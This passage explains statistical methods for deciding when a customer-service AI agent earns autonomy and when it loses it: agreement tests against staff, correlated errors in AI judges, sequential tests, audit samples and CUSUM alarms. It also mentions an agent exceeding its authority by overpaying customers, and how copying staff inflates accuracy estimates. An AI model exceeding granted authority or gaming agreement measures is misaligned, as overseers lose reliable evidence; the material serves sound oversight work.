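Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 cases that they have all judged. For 100 large refunds and three employees, the test would work as follows:

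1. Leave out one employee, say Ana. For each refund, compare how well the agent's decision and Ana's decision each match those of the other two.
2. Count how often the agent does at least as well as Ana, and how often she does at least as well as the agent. Ties count for both. If the agent does better in 8 cases, Ana does better in 12 and they tie in 80, the figures are 88% and 92%.
3. Give the agent an allowance because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
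4. Test whether Ana's lead is smaller than the allowance by more than chance would explain. Here, her lead of 4 points passes with an allowance of 15 but not with one of 10.
5. Repeat this for the other two employees and correct for having run several tests. The agent passes if it beats at least half of the employees, which here means two of the three.

The allowance lets an agent pass even if it matches the group slightly less well than each employee does. A company should choose the allowance based on the harm that errors could do and the cost of review.

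Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, which is another reason to test each kind of work separately.

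The test rewards agreement with the group, but the group can be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that for choices between fixed options, an ideal judge under their test always gives the majority answer. If two of the three employees misread the refund policy in the same way, an agent that reads it correctly loses to them.

The original test also requires the same people to judge every case, which is awkward for a team that works in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, although each case still needs at least three human answers. The method repeatedly draws a random set of cases and picks, for example, three human answers for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's answer and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, the model passes if the test shows that it increases disagreement by no more than 10%.

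Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 cases. Success depended mainly on the task, so a company can't assume that a model that passed elsewhere will also pass when tested on the company's own refund cases.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answer

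A majority decision by several independent reviewers can be more accurate than one reviewer's decision. If three employees are each 95% accurate and their mistakes are independent, their majority decision is right 99.3% of the time. A perfect agent would then agree with the majority 99.3% of the time, so the company could use a 97% threshold. But if 3% of requests involve a rule that all three employees learned wrongly, the majority can't be more than 97% accurate, even if more colleagues who learned it the same way join them.

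The company can also estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement among three or more decision-makers. The first formula in this discussion of human mistakes can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*h* − 1)(2*a* − 1).

Suppose the agent agrees with Ana and with Ben 92.3% of the time each, and Ana and Ben agree with each other 90.5% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.846, 0.846 and 0.81. Multiplying the agent's two figures and dividing by the third cancels out the employees' accuracy:

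(2*a* − 1)² = 0.846 × 0.846 / 0.81 ≈ 0.884,

so *a* is 97%. The company has recovered the agent's accuracy without knowing the right answer to a single case.

The method overestimates the agent's accuracy if the agent copies people. Suppose an agent gives Ana and Ben's answer when they agree and picks one of their answers at random when they don't. It would be only 95% accurate, but it would agree with each of them about 95.3% of the time, so the method would estimate its accuracy at slightly over 100%. That impossible result is a useful warning, but a smaller amount of copying would produce an estimate that is too high and still looks reasonable.

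The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more flexible method in 1979, which gives each person a separate error rate for each type of decision. In its usual form, it starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates everyone's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to reliable people, and repeats these steps until the results settle. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that this method can separate a person's systematic bias from random error, and that later versions also estimate each case's difficulty.

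In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two decision-makers are enough if there are two groups of cases. In a single group, the agent and an employee can produce four combinations of "pay" and "refuse". The four frequencies must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of requests that deserve payment, and two error rates each for the agent and the employee. A second group, such as refunds from another country, adds three more independent frequencies but only one unknown, its own share of deserving requests. The company then has six independent frequencies for six unknowns.

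This works only if the two groups have different shares of deserving requests and the agent's error rates are the same in both groups, as are the employee's. Within each group, their mistakes must also be independent of each other among requests with the same correct answer. Equal error rates are doubtful for an agent that may interpret some customers' requests more accurately than others'.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses similar conditions to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The method needs either two annotators with distinct groups of cases or at least three informative annotators. According to the paper, collecting more cases with a fixed number of annotators generally does not remove the bias from their mistakes.

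The FDA is cautious about such models because their assumptions are hard to check and two models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different error rates. It recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. A company could do the same and grant the agent autonomy over small refunds only if its error rate stays below 5% under every plausible set of assumptions.

Later outcomes sometimes show more directly whether a decision was correct. A parcel that comes back as undeliverable may show that the agent recorded the wrong address, and a customer who asks to reopen a closed account may have only wanted to stop receiving emails. However, the company sees only the outcome of the decision that took effect. If an employee keeps an account open when the agent would have closed it, nobody learns how the customer would have reacted to the closure. Some customers who are wrongly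 refused a refund never complain, and some reasonable decisions have bad outcomes. Outcomes are most useful for task categories where nearly all mistakes are discovered quickly, as with undeliverable parcels.

### Using another AI model as the judge

A company might save money by asking a second AI model to check the agent. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose both are 95% accurate on 1,000 small refunds, so each gets 50 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree 90.5% of the time, and the agent would miss the 97% threshold. If they shared 40 mistakes, they would disagree on only 20 refunds, and the agent would pass with 98% agreement.

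Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

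Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps an old judge could therefore see the agreement rate fall as the agent improves.

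A panel of judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

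*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. The Dawid–Skene method reduced the panel's accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 70.7%, because it can count shared errors as evidence of reliability.

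Human panels seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence datasets. This estimate is rougher because it comes from simulated panels drawn from the pooled human answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

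Many of the models in these experiments are now old, but newer ones may not be more independent. Like Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and also that model judges favour models similar to themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

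An AI judge can still help find mistakes, because a disagreement between two models is a good reason for a person to check the case. The judge's approval is much weaker evidence. The company should have employees review a random sample of the cases where the judge and the agent agree, as it would where two human decisions agree, and use the results to correct the judge's figures.

### When agreement is the goal

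Some cases have no correct answer, although everything so far assumes that they do. Suppose a customer whose parcel arrived two days late asks for a goodwill credit, and company policy leaves such credits to employees' judgement. Nothing in the order history proves that $10 is right and $12 is wrong. Omar and colleagues point out that in many uses of AI, such as rating the quality of a response, human judgement defines the correct label.

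For decisions such as how much money to offer a customer, matching a person can be the aim itself. The head of customer service has the authority to give away the company's money and is accountable for the amount. If the head would offer $10, an agent that offers $30 has exceeded the authority the company gave it, even if another company would pay $30.

This makes it important to choose whose judgement counts. If two employees would offer a credit and a third would refuse, the agent's decision can match at most two of them, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 67%. The company could instead measure agreement with the head of customer service, who sets the policy. Calderon and colleagues have a version of their test for comparing a model with a single expert.

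A person who gives one answer may also accept others. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish between asking people to pick one rating and asking them to mark every rating they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of whether text was toxic. The model that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one reasonable rating.

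For goodwill credits, the head of customer service could mark a range of acceptable amounts, such as $5 to $15. An offer of $12 would count as a match even if an employee had given $10, but an offer of $30 would not. The ranges need to be reasonably narrow, because an agent can match a very wide one without showing much judgement.

People also disagree with their own earlier decisions. The company could show the head some old cases again after a few weeks, with the earlier decisions hidden. If the head repeats the same decision only 85% of the time, it makes no sense to require 97% agreement from the agent.

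The main objection to agreement as a goal is that human judgement can be unfair or based on false beliefs. If employees give larger credits to customers who write polished complaints, an agent that matches them perfectly will do the same. The responsible person might reject that pattern if they saw it, so the company should measure agreement and also compare credits across groups of customers.

Many decisions mix facts with judgement, and the company can check the two separately. When a customer writes about closing an account, whether they asked to close it or only to stop marketing emails is a matter of fact, but whether to offer a discount first is a matter of judgement. Suppose 10 of the 40 monthly disagreements on closures are about what the customer asked for and the other 30 are about the discount. The company should find out who misread the 10 requests. For the other 30, it first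 needs to decide when to offer a discount, because until then neither the agent nor the employee has a policy to apply correctly.

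## How many cases and how long a window

An agreement rate from a small number of cases can be high by luck. Promotion should depend on the agent's true rate, which is the rate it would show over a very long run of similar cases. A window gives only an estimate of that true rate.

Suppose the agent matches staff on 50 small refunds in a row. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 2% would do this 36% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would do it 8% of the time, so the perfect record is weak evidence. Statisticians express this with a 95% upper limit, which is the true disagreement rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time.

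| Disagreements | Cases | Observed disagreement rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 250 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The 50 clean cases have the lowest observed disagreement rate but the highest upper limit. Jarmak points out that nine approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90%, but the second figure is much more precise. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 39% for the ten cases and 16% for the hundred.

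For a clean record, the limit is easy to derive. If the true disagreement rate is *p*, the chance of *n* matches in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same formula for side effects that no patient had in a small trial. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. It gives 6% for 50 clean cases and 1% for 300.

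With one, two, three or four disagreements, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7, 6.3, 7.8 or 9.2. Four disagreements in 250 cases therefore give an upper bound of 9.2/250, or about 3.7%, close to the exact 3.6%.

The upper limit is the highest rate that the data don't rule out, not an estimate of the true rate. Fifty refunds without a disagreement don't rule out that the agent disagrees with staff 5.8% of the time, but they don't suggest that it does. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more common than they are.

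### False promotion and false refusal

A promotion rule can make two mistakes. It can promote an agent that isn't good enough, or refuse one that is. Consider a rule that requires more than 98% agreement in 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements:

| True agreement rate | Expected disagreements in 250 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% |
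| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% |

If the company wants to promote agents with 99% agreement and keep out those with 96%, it will wrongly promote about 3% of the agents at 96% and wrongly refuse about 11% of those at 99%. An agent at exactly 98% fails more often than it passes.

Factories call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, because the buyer suffers when a bad batch passes and the supplier suffers when a good one fails. BSI's international standard *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* lists inspection plans by the size of the two risks.

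The company's rule for small refunds, 97% agreement in 1,000 cases, reliably separates an agent that only breaks even from one that agrees with humans 98% of the time. An agent with a true agreement rate of exactly 95%, the break-even point, would score at least 95% in more than half of all 1,000-case windows but would reach 97% in only about one in 800. An agent with a true rate of 98% would pass 99% of the time.

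### Testing again and again

These figures are for a single test. If the company tests the 96% agent in 12 separate windows of 250 cases, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.027)^12 ≈ 28%.

Small refunds produce 12 such windows in three months. If the software recalculates the rate after every case, using the latest 250, the chance is even higher because those rolling windows include the 12 separate ones. *The Digital Apprentice* uses separate windows for promotion and allows rolling ones only for monitoring, but it doesn't set a window size or limit the number of attempts.

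Testing many categories adds to the problem. Suppose the company has 20 categories, and the agent's true rate is 96% in 15 of them and 99% in the other five. After one test of each, the company will have promoted, on average, 4.5 of the five good categories and 0.4 of the 15 weak ones. After 12 tests, it will almost certainly have promoted all five good ones, along with about four weak ones. Nearly half of the promoted categories would then be below the company's standard.

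*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking control programs for robots, notes that many common forms of p-hacking (analysing data until something appears significant) rely on stopping a trial when the results look good.

### A fixed test date

The simplest remedy is to test only once, at a time chosen in advance. Jarmak recommends starting from the smallest increase in failures that would make promotion a mistake, then working out how many cases are needed to detect that increase. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of promoting an agent that agrees with humans 96% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of refusing one that agrees 99% of the time, it needs 261 cases and should allow no more than five disagreements.

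If the company doesn't want to wait indefinitely after a failed test, it can plan a series of 12 tests and make each one stricter than a single test would be. With at most two disagreements allowed in each window of 250 cases, the 96% agent has a 0.24% chance of passing any one test and about a 3% chance of passing at least one of the 12. The 99% agent passes each test 54% of the time, so it needs about two attempts on average.

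A fixed test can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that checks whether a change has made an AI agent worse. An agent passes if the whole 95% interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. With a threshold of 85%, an observed success rate of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

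Allowing an "inconclusive" result is more honest than forcing a yes or no, but testers will be tempted to keep adding runs until the agent passes. The interval is valid only if the number of runs is chosen beforehand, so adding more would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

### Wald's sequential test

A test with a fixed number of cases wastes reviews when the result is clear early. If the agent disagrees with staff on ten of the first 20 refunds, reviewing the other 241 is unnecessary. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that allows a decision after any case while still controlling the rates of false positives and false negatives.

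The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad agent than a good one. For a bad agent with 4% disagreement, a good one with 1% and a 5% chance of each mistake, it works as follows:

1. Start at zero.
2. After a disagreement, add ln(0.04/0.01), or 1.386, because a disagreement is four times as likely from the bad agent.
3. After a match, add ln(0.96/0.99), which is −0.031, because a match is slightly more likely from the good agent.
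4. Refuse promotion if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944. Promote if it falls to −2.944. Otherwise, wait for the next case.

The company can turn the scores into a table and simply count:

| Disagreements so far | Promote after this many cases | Refuse if the latest disagreement comes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | – |
| 1 | 142 | – |
| 2 | 188 | – |
| 3 | 234 | Case 42 |
| 4 | 280 | Case 88 |
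| 5 | 326 | Case 134 |

An agent with no disagreements earns promotion after 96 cases, and each disagreement adds 46 more. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 160 cases on average for an agent whose true agreement rate is 99% and about 100 for one at 96%, compared with 261 for the fixed test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average at those two agreement rates.

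*Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC), gives a similar example. Its test distinguishes devices that survive 20 hours of use 90.5% of the time from devices that survive 81.9% of the time. The test allows a 12.8% chance of rejecting the better devices and the same chance of accepting the worse ones, so a device can pass after only 20 trials without a failure.

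People who evaluate AI systems now use such tests to save money. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks, and reports that Wald's test needed 78% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) used other sequential methods to compare robot control programs and saved 25% to 35% of 2,000 simulated trials. These methods save the most trials when the difference being tested is large, and can save none when it is small.

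The test is harder to settle when an agent's true rate lies between the two chosen ones. At about 97.8% agreement, the score doesn't tend to rise or fall, so the test takes longer and its result is close to a coin toss. The company should set the lower rate at a level it couldn't accept and choose a maximum number of cases in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents another method for comparing robots, which requires the tester to set an error rate and a maximum number of trials before starting.

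A refusal to grant autonomy also has to count in later attempts. If the company resets the score after each refusal and tries again, a bad agent gets a new 5% chance of passing every time.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test is for choosing between two particular rates. A company may prefer to see a range for the true rate and check it every morning, which it can do with a confidence sequence. This gives a new interval after every case, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval, by contrast, is valid only at a number of cases fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, the company can look as often as it likes and promote the agent the first time the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit.

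Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed general methods for constructing these sequences. One motivation was online experiments that compare two versions of a website. Companies often monitor these experiments continuously, using statistics designed to be checked only once.

The easiest construction divides the allowed 5% chance of error among all the checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about how AI models work internally, gives check number *n* the share

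*δₙ* = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²).

The shares add up to 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The interval after *n* cases is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/*δₙ*) / (2*n*)).

This formula is too crude to be useful for small refunds. After 1,000 cases the margin is 9.5 percentage points, and narrowing it to two points would take about 31,000 cases, or more than two and a half years. The margin is this wide because the formula allows for as much variation as a rate near 50% would have, while rates near 97% vary much less.

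The older method of mixtures, which Howard and colleagues also describe, can take account of this. Suppose the company wants to rule out a true disagreement rate of 5%. It compares how likely the results are at that rate with how likely they are on average across all possible rates. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then every number of disagreements from 0 to *n* is equally likely too, with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Let *P* be the chance of exactly the observed number of disagreements at a true rate of 5%. The comparison is then the ratio

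1 / ((*n* + 1)*P*).

If the true rate really is 5%, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The mathematical result behind this is Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also recommends for monitoring automated risk decisions, although its own experiments use simple thresholds. The company can therefore promote the agent as soon as (*n* + 1)*P* is 0.05 or less:

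| Disagreements | Cases | (*n* + 1)*P* | Promote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 10 | 500 | 0.146 | Not yet |
| 12 | 600 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.56 | Not yet |

Being able to look at any time takes more cases. A single planned test needs only 59 clean cases to rule out a 5% disagreement rate, while this rule needs 158. Thirty disagreements in 1,000 cases would pass the company's fixed rule for small refunds but not this one. Howard and colleagues report that their best intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. But halving an interval's width takes about four times as many cases, so even that difference can require many more of them.

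For a category with thousands of cases a month, a fixed test date is simpler and has little downside. Sequential methods are more useful when each answer is expensive. For example, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses other models' past answers to choose which benchmark questions to ask a new one, and updates a confidence sequence after each answer so the tester can stop early.

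Bayesian methods also let a tester stop early. The tester starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each true rate is before any data arrive, and updates it after every case. *Knowing When to Stop* argues that the updated estimate is valid whatever the reason for stopping, because it depends only on the prior and the data. But this doesn't limit how often a particular weak agent would be promoted. If a company expects most agents to be excellent and promotes each one as soon as it is 95% sure the agent is good enough, it could promote weak agents with a true rate of 96% much more than 5% of the time.

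None of these methods automatically corrects for testing 20 categories. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing an agent on many scenarios, and the company could use it for categories. For each category, it would calculate the chance that an agent exactly at the unacceptable rate would do as well as this agent did. The category with the lowest chance passes if that chance is at most 5%/20, or 0.25%. The next lowest must be at most 5%/19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false promotion below 5%, but it nearly doubles the number of clean cases the first category needs, from 74 to 147 to rule out 4% disagreement, for example. *AnyRank* similarly moves the error allowance from comparisons it has settled to those still open.

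This much caution makes sense if one false promotion would be a disaster. If a mistake costs $20, as with order queries, the company can reasonably test each category separately and accept sometimes having to reverse a promotion.

### Long and short windows

Everything so far assumes that the agent's true rate stays the same. If it can change, more cases aren't always better, because the older ones may come from an agent or a workload that no longer exists.

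Scores from a short window vary a lot by chance. AWS calculates its scores over 50 actions. An agent that is right 95% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 90% or lower in about 10% of such windows, and 100% in about 8%.

A long window is slow to reflect a drop in agreement. Suppose the agent matches staff on 98% of small refunds, then a change to the payment system lowers the rate to 90%. With a window of 1,000 cases, the measured rate would stay at or above 97% for about the next 125 refunds, so the company could promote the agent just after it got much worse. A window of 100 would show the drop within a few days. But even if the agent's underlying rate stayed at 98%, its measured rate would fall below 97% by chance in 14% of those short windows.

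The company can combine the two by requiring 97% agreement over 1,000 cases and no more than ten disagreements in the latest 200. An agent whose agreement rate is still 98% would fail the second condition less than 1% of the time, and one whose rate had fallen to 90% would pass it about 1% of the time. The company needs a different design for alarms after promotion, because staff then review only some of the cases.

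A known change to the model or prompts already starts a new window, but unannounced changes are harder to handle. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without telling anyone. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that such drift during an evaluation can make its stopping decisions unreliable. Some of Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences remain valid when the agent's rate changes, but they then describe its average over all cases so far, which may be quite different from its current rate.

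### Counting cases or days

A 1,000-case window covers five days of address changes, a month of small refunds and ten months of account closures. A 30-day window covers 6,000 address changes but only 100 closures. Fixing the number of cases gives every category similar precision, while fixing the number of days ensures that the window covers the same variety of circumstances for each category.

Five days of address changes might not include a weekend or the end of the month, when many people move house, and might involve only a few of the employees who handle these changes. A rule can therefore set a minimum for both the number of cases and the length of the window, for example 1,000 cases and four full weeks.

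A short window can miss seasonal changes. Suppose the agent matches staff on 98% of small refunds for most of the year but on only 88% after Christmas, when people return gifts without a receipt. A window in March would miss this drop. Waiting a full year before every promotion would be wasteful, so the company could promote the category in spring and return it to approval mode each December until staff have seen how the agent handles the season. It could also make gift returns a separate category.

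The calculations in this section also assume that cases are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. But real cases often come in clusters. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, dozens of customers ask for a refund for the same reason, and the agent will probably get nearly all of those requests right or nearly all wrong.

The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of AI judges works here too. If cases come in groups of *m* and the average correlation between results within a group is *φ*, then *n* cases are worth about

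*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 refunds are worth about 345. If the agent always treats every refund in a group alike, they are worth only 50, one for each group. A clean record would then have an upper limit of 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty with AI systems in use, because guarantees must hold over repeated interactions that depend on one another. The company can reduce the problem by counting each incident once, or by limiting how many cases from one customer or one day enter the window. It should also spread the reviews among several employees because, as Jarmak points out, decisions reviewed by one person measure that person as well as the agent.

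### Applying this to the five categories

The table compares last month's results with the error limits the company derived from its costs. It counts every disagreement as an agent error and assumes cases are independent. The last two columns show how many consecutive cases without a disagreement would be needed to rule out an error rate above the limit, and how long it would take to collect them.

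| Task category | Error limit | Upper limit from last month | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 2.5% | 1.2% | 119 | Less than a day |
| Order queries | 12.5% | 2.5% | 23 | Less than a day |
| Small refunds | 5% | 6.3% | 59 | 2 days |
| Large refunds | 0.5% | 24% | 598 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Account closures | 0.125% | 49% | 2,396 | 2 years |

Address changes and order queries are already within their limits, even after allowing for chance. Small refunds are not, since last month's 50 disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of 6.3%. Large refunds could produce enough evidence in less than two months, but only if the agent became far better.

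An agent can't realistically earn autonomy over account closures this way. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.125% requires 2,400 clean cases (3/0.00125). A single disagreement would raise this to about 3,800 cases, which would take more than three years to collect. An agent whose true error rate was half the limit would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,400 closures without a mistake. For a 90% chance, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 23,000. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale when they try to show that fatal crashes are rare.

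The company would also have to keep the same model and prompts for the whole two years, while AI companies release better models every few months. Running the agent on old closures would produce cases faster, but with employees wrong on 10% of them, even a perfect agent would disagree with the employees in about 240 of 2,400 cases. Senior staff would have to determine the right answer in every case.

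The company has no similar work to pool closures with. But if it let customers restore closed accounts, it could raise the error limit to 5%. It would then need only 59 clean cases, which it could collect in less than three weeks. Until then, it can have an employee review every closure for $200 a month.

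## Checking the agent after promotion and withdrawing autonomy

After promotion, staff produce much less of the evidence that justified it. Before promotion, an employee decided every address change, and that decision could be compared with the agent's. In autonomous mode, the agent settles 6,000 requests a month alone, and agreement can't be measured in a category that nobody reviews. The 99% agreement rate for address changes can only come from the time before promotion or from cases that staff still check.

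Returned parcels and complaints reveal some of the agent's mistakes, but not how common mistakes are. If a quarter of the customers with a wrong address write in, 60 errors produce 15 complaints. A rise to 20 complaints could mean that the agent has got worse, or only that more people are ordering presents and notice a wrong address sooner.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the judge may act on information missing from the file, which makes the figures hard to correct afterwards. An employee who spot-checks only the address changes that look odd creates the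 same problem.

Automatic measures don't solve the problem either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that correct answers often arrive late or never, so teams watch substitutes such as response times, shifts in the incoming data and scores from an AI evaluator. Neither a shift in the requests nor the absence of one proves whether the agent is making more mistakes.

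### The audit sample

Software picks finished cases at random for employees to review. Because this audit sample is random, its error rate estimates the rate for the whole category. Utah's prescription pilots also have later phases of review.

If the company audits 5% of address changes, staff check 300 cases a month. They should find about 3 errors if the agent's error rate is 1%, and about 12 if it has risen to 4%. If the company raises an alarm at eight or more errors a month, it would do so in about 1% of months at the 1% error rate and about 91% of months at the 4% rate.

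The number of audited cases matters more than the percentage. Auditing 5% of small refunds would give only 50 cases a month. Under the company's rule, the agent loses autonomy over small refunds if agreement in the audit sample falls below 95%, which would take three disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 98% would have at least three in about 8% of months, giving it a 62% chance of losing autonomy by chance within a year. With 300 audited refunds a month, the chance of losing autonomy this way in any month falls below 0.1%.

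Auditors should decide each case without seeing what the agent did. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for checking AI judges that grade clinical notes. It also recommends analysing any extra samples of high-risk cases separately from the random sample. At six minutes each, 300 blind audits a month would take 30 hours, compared with 200 hours for approving every address change.

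Auditors make mistakes too, so a senior employee should settle each disagreement. Errors that the agent and the auditor both make will still go unnoticed, but that matters less for an alarm, which only has to detect a change.

A second AI model could check every case, so that a small human audit gives a more precise estimate of the agent's error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests such a method on a question-answering model that starts to receive harder questions partway through. More accurate checking models gave tighter limits on the deployed model's running error rate. Human audits are still necessary because the second model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

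### A cumulative sum alarm

A monthly count is slow to reveal a problem that starts in the first week. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running score that adds up small excesses as they occur. It resembles Wald's sequential test, but the score can't fall below zero, so a long good record can't hide a recent decline.

Suppose staff audit 75 address changes a week. On average, they should find 0.75 errors if the error rate is 1%, and 3 if it is 4%. The company chooses a number in between, such as 1.5, and does the following:

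1. Start the score at zero.
2. Each week, add the number of errors found and subtract 1.5. If the result is negative, set the score to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 4.

| Week | Errors found | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

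An agent with a 1% error rate produces three or more errors in about one week in 25, so week 3 alone is weak evidence that this agent's error rate is higher than 1%. The score rises because the agent keeps making more errors than expected.

A lower alarm threshold detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms:

| Alarm threshold | Average time to detect a rise to 4% | Average time between false alarms at 1% |
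|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 weeks | 14 months |
| 3 | 2.7 weeks | 4 years |
| 4 | 3.4 weeks | 14 years |

A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 raises the alarm sooner and gives fewer false alarms than the monthly rule of eight errors, which takes more than four weeks on average to raise the alarm and gives a false one about once in seven years. The CUSUM is slow to detect smaller changes. If the error rate rose only to 2%, the score would not tend to climb, and the alarm could take months. The company can accept that delay because reviewing address changes is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5%.

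Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. They haven't tested this, although similar charts already exist for surgical results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies a CUSUM to gaps between groups of people, but only with simulated drift.

An alarm shows that disagreements have increased, but not why. The agent may have changed, customers may be asking for different things, or the auditors may have become stricter. *The Digital Apprentice* matches the response to the cause. If the agent has got worse, the company restores the earlier version and reviews more of its work. If the experts now work differently, the agent needs new examples. If the scoring criteria have changed, the company has to rescore old cases before comparing them with new ones.

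### Slow promotion and fast demotion

Late demotion usually costs more than late promotion, but for address changes each costs $7,200 a month. At a 4% error rate, autonomy costs $24,000 a month in mistakes, while approval mode costs $16,800 in reviews and missed mistakes. At a 1% error rate, autonomy costs $6,000 and approval mode costs $13,200.

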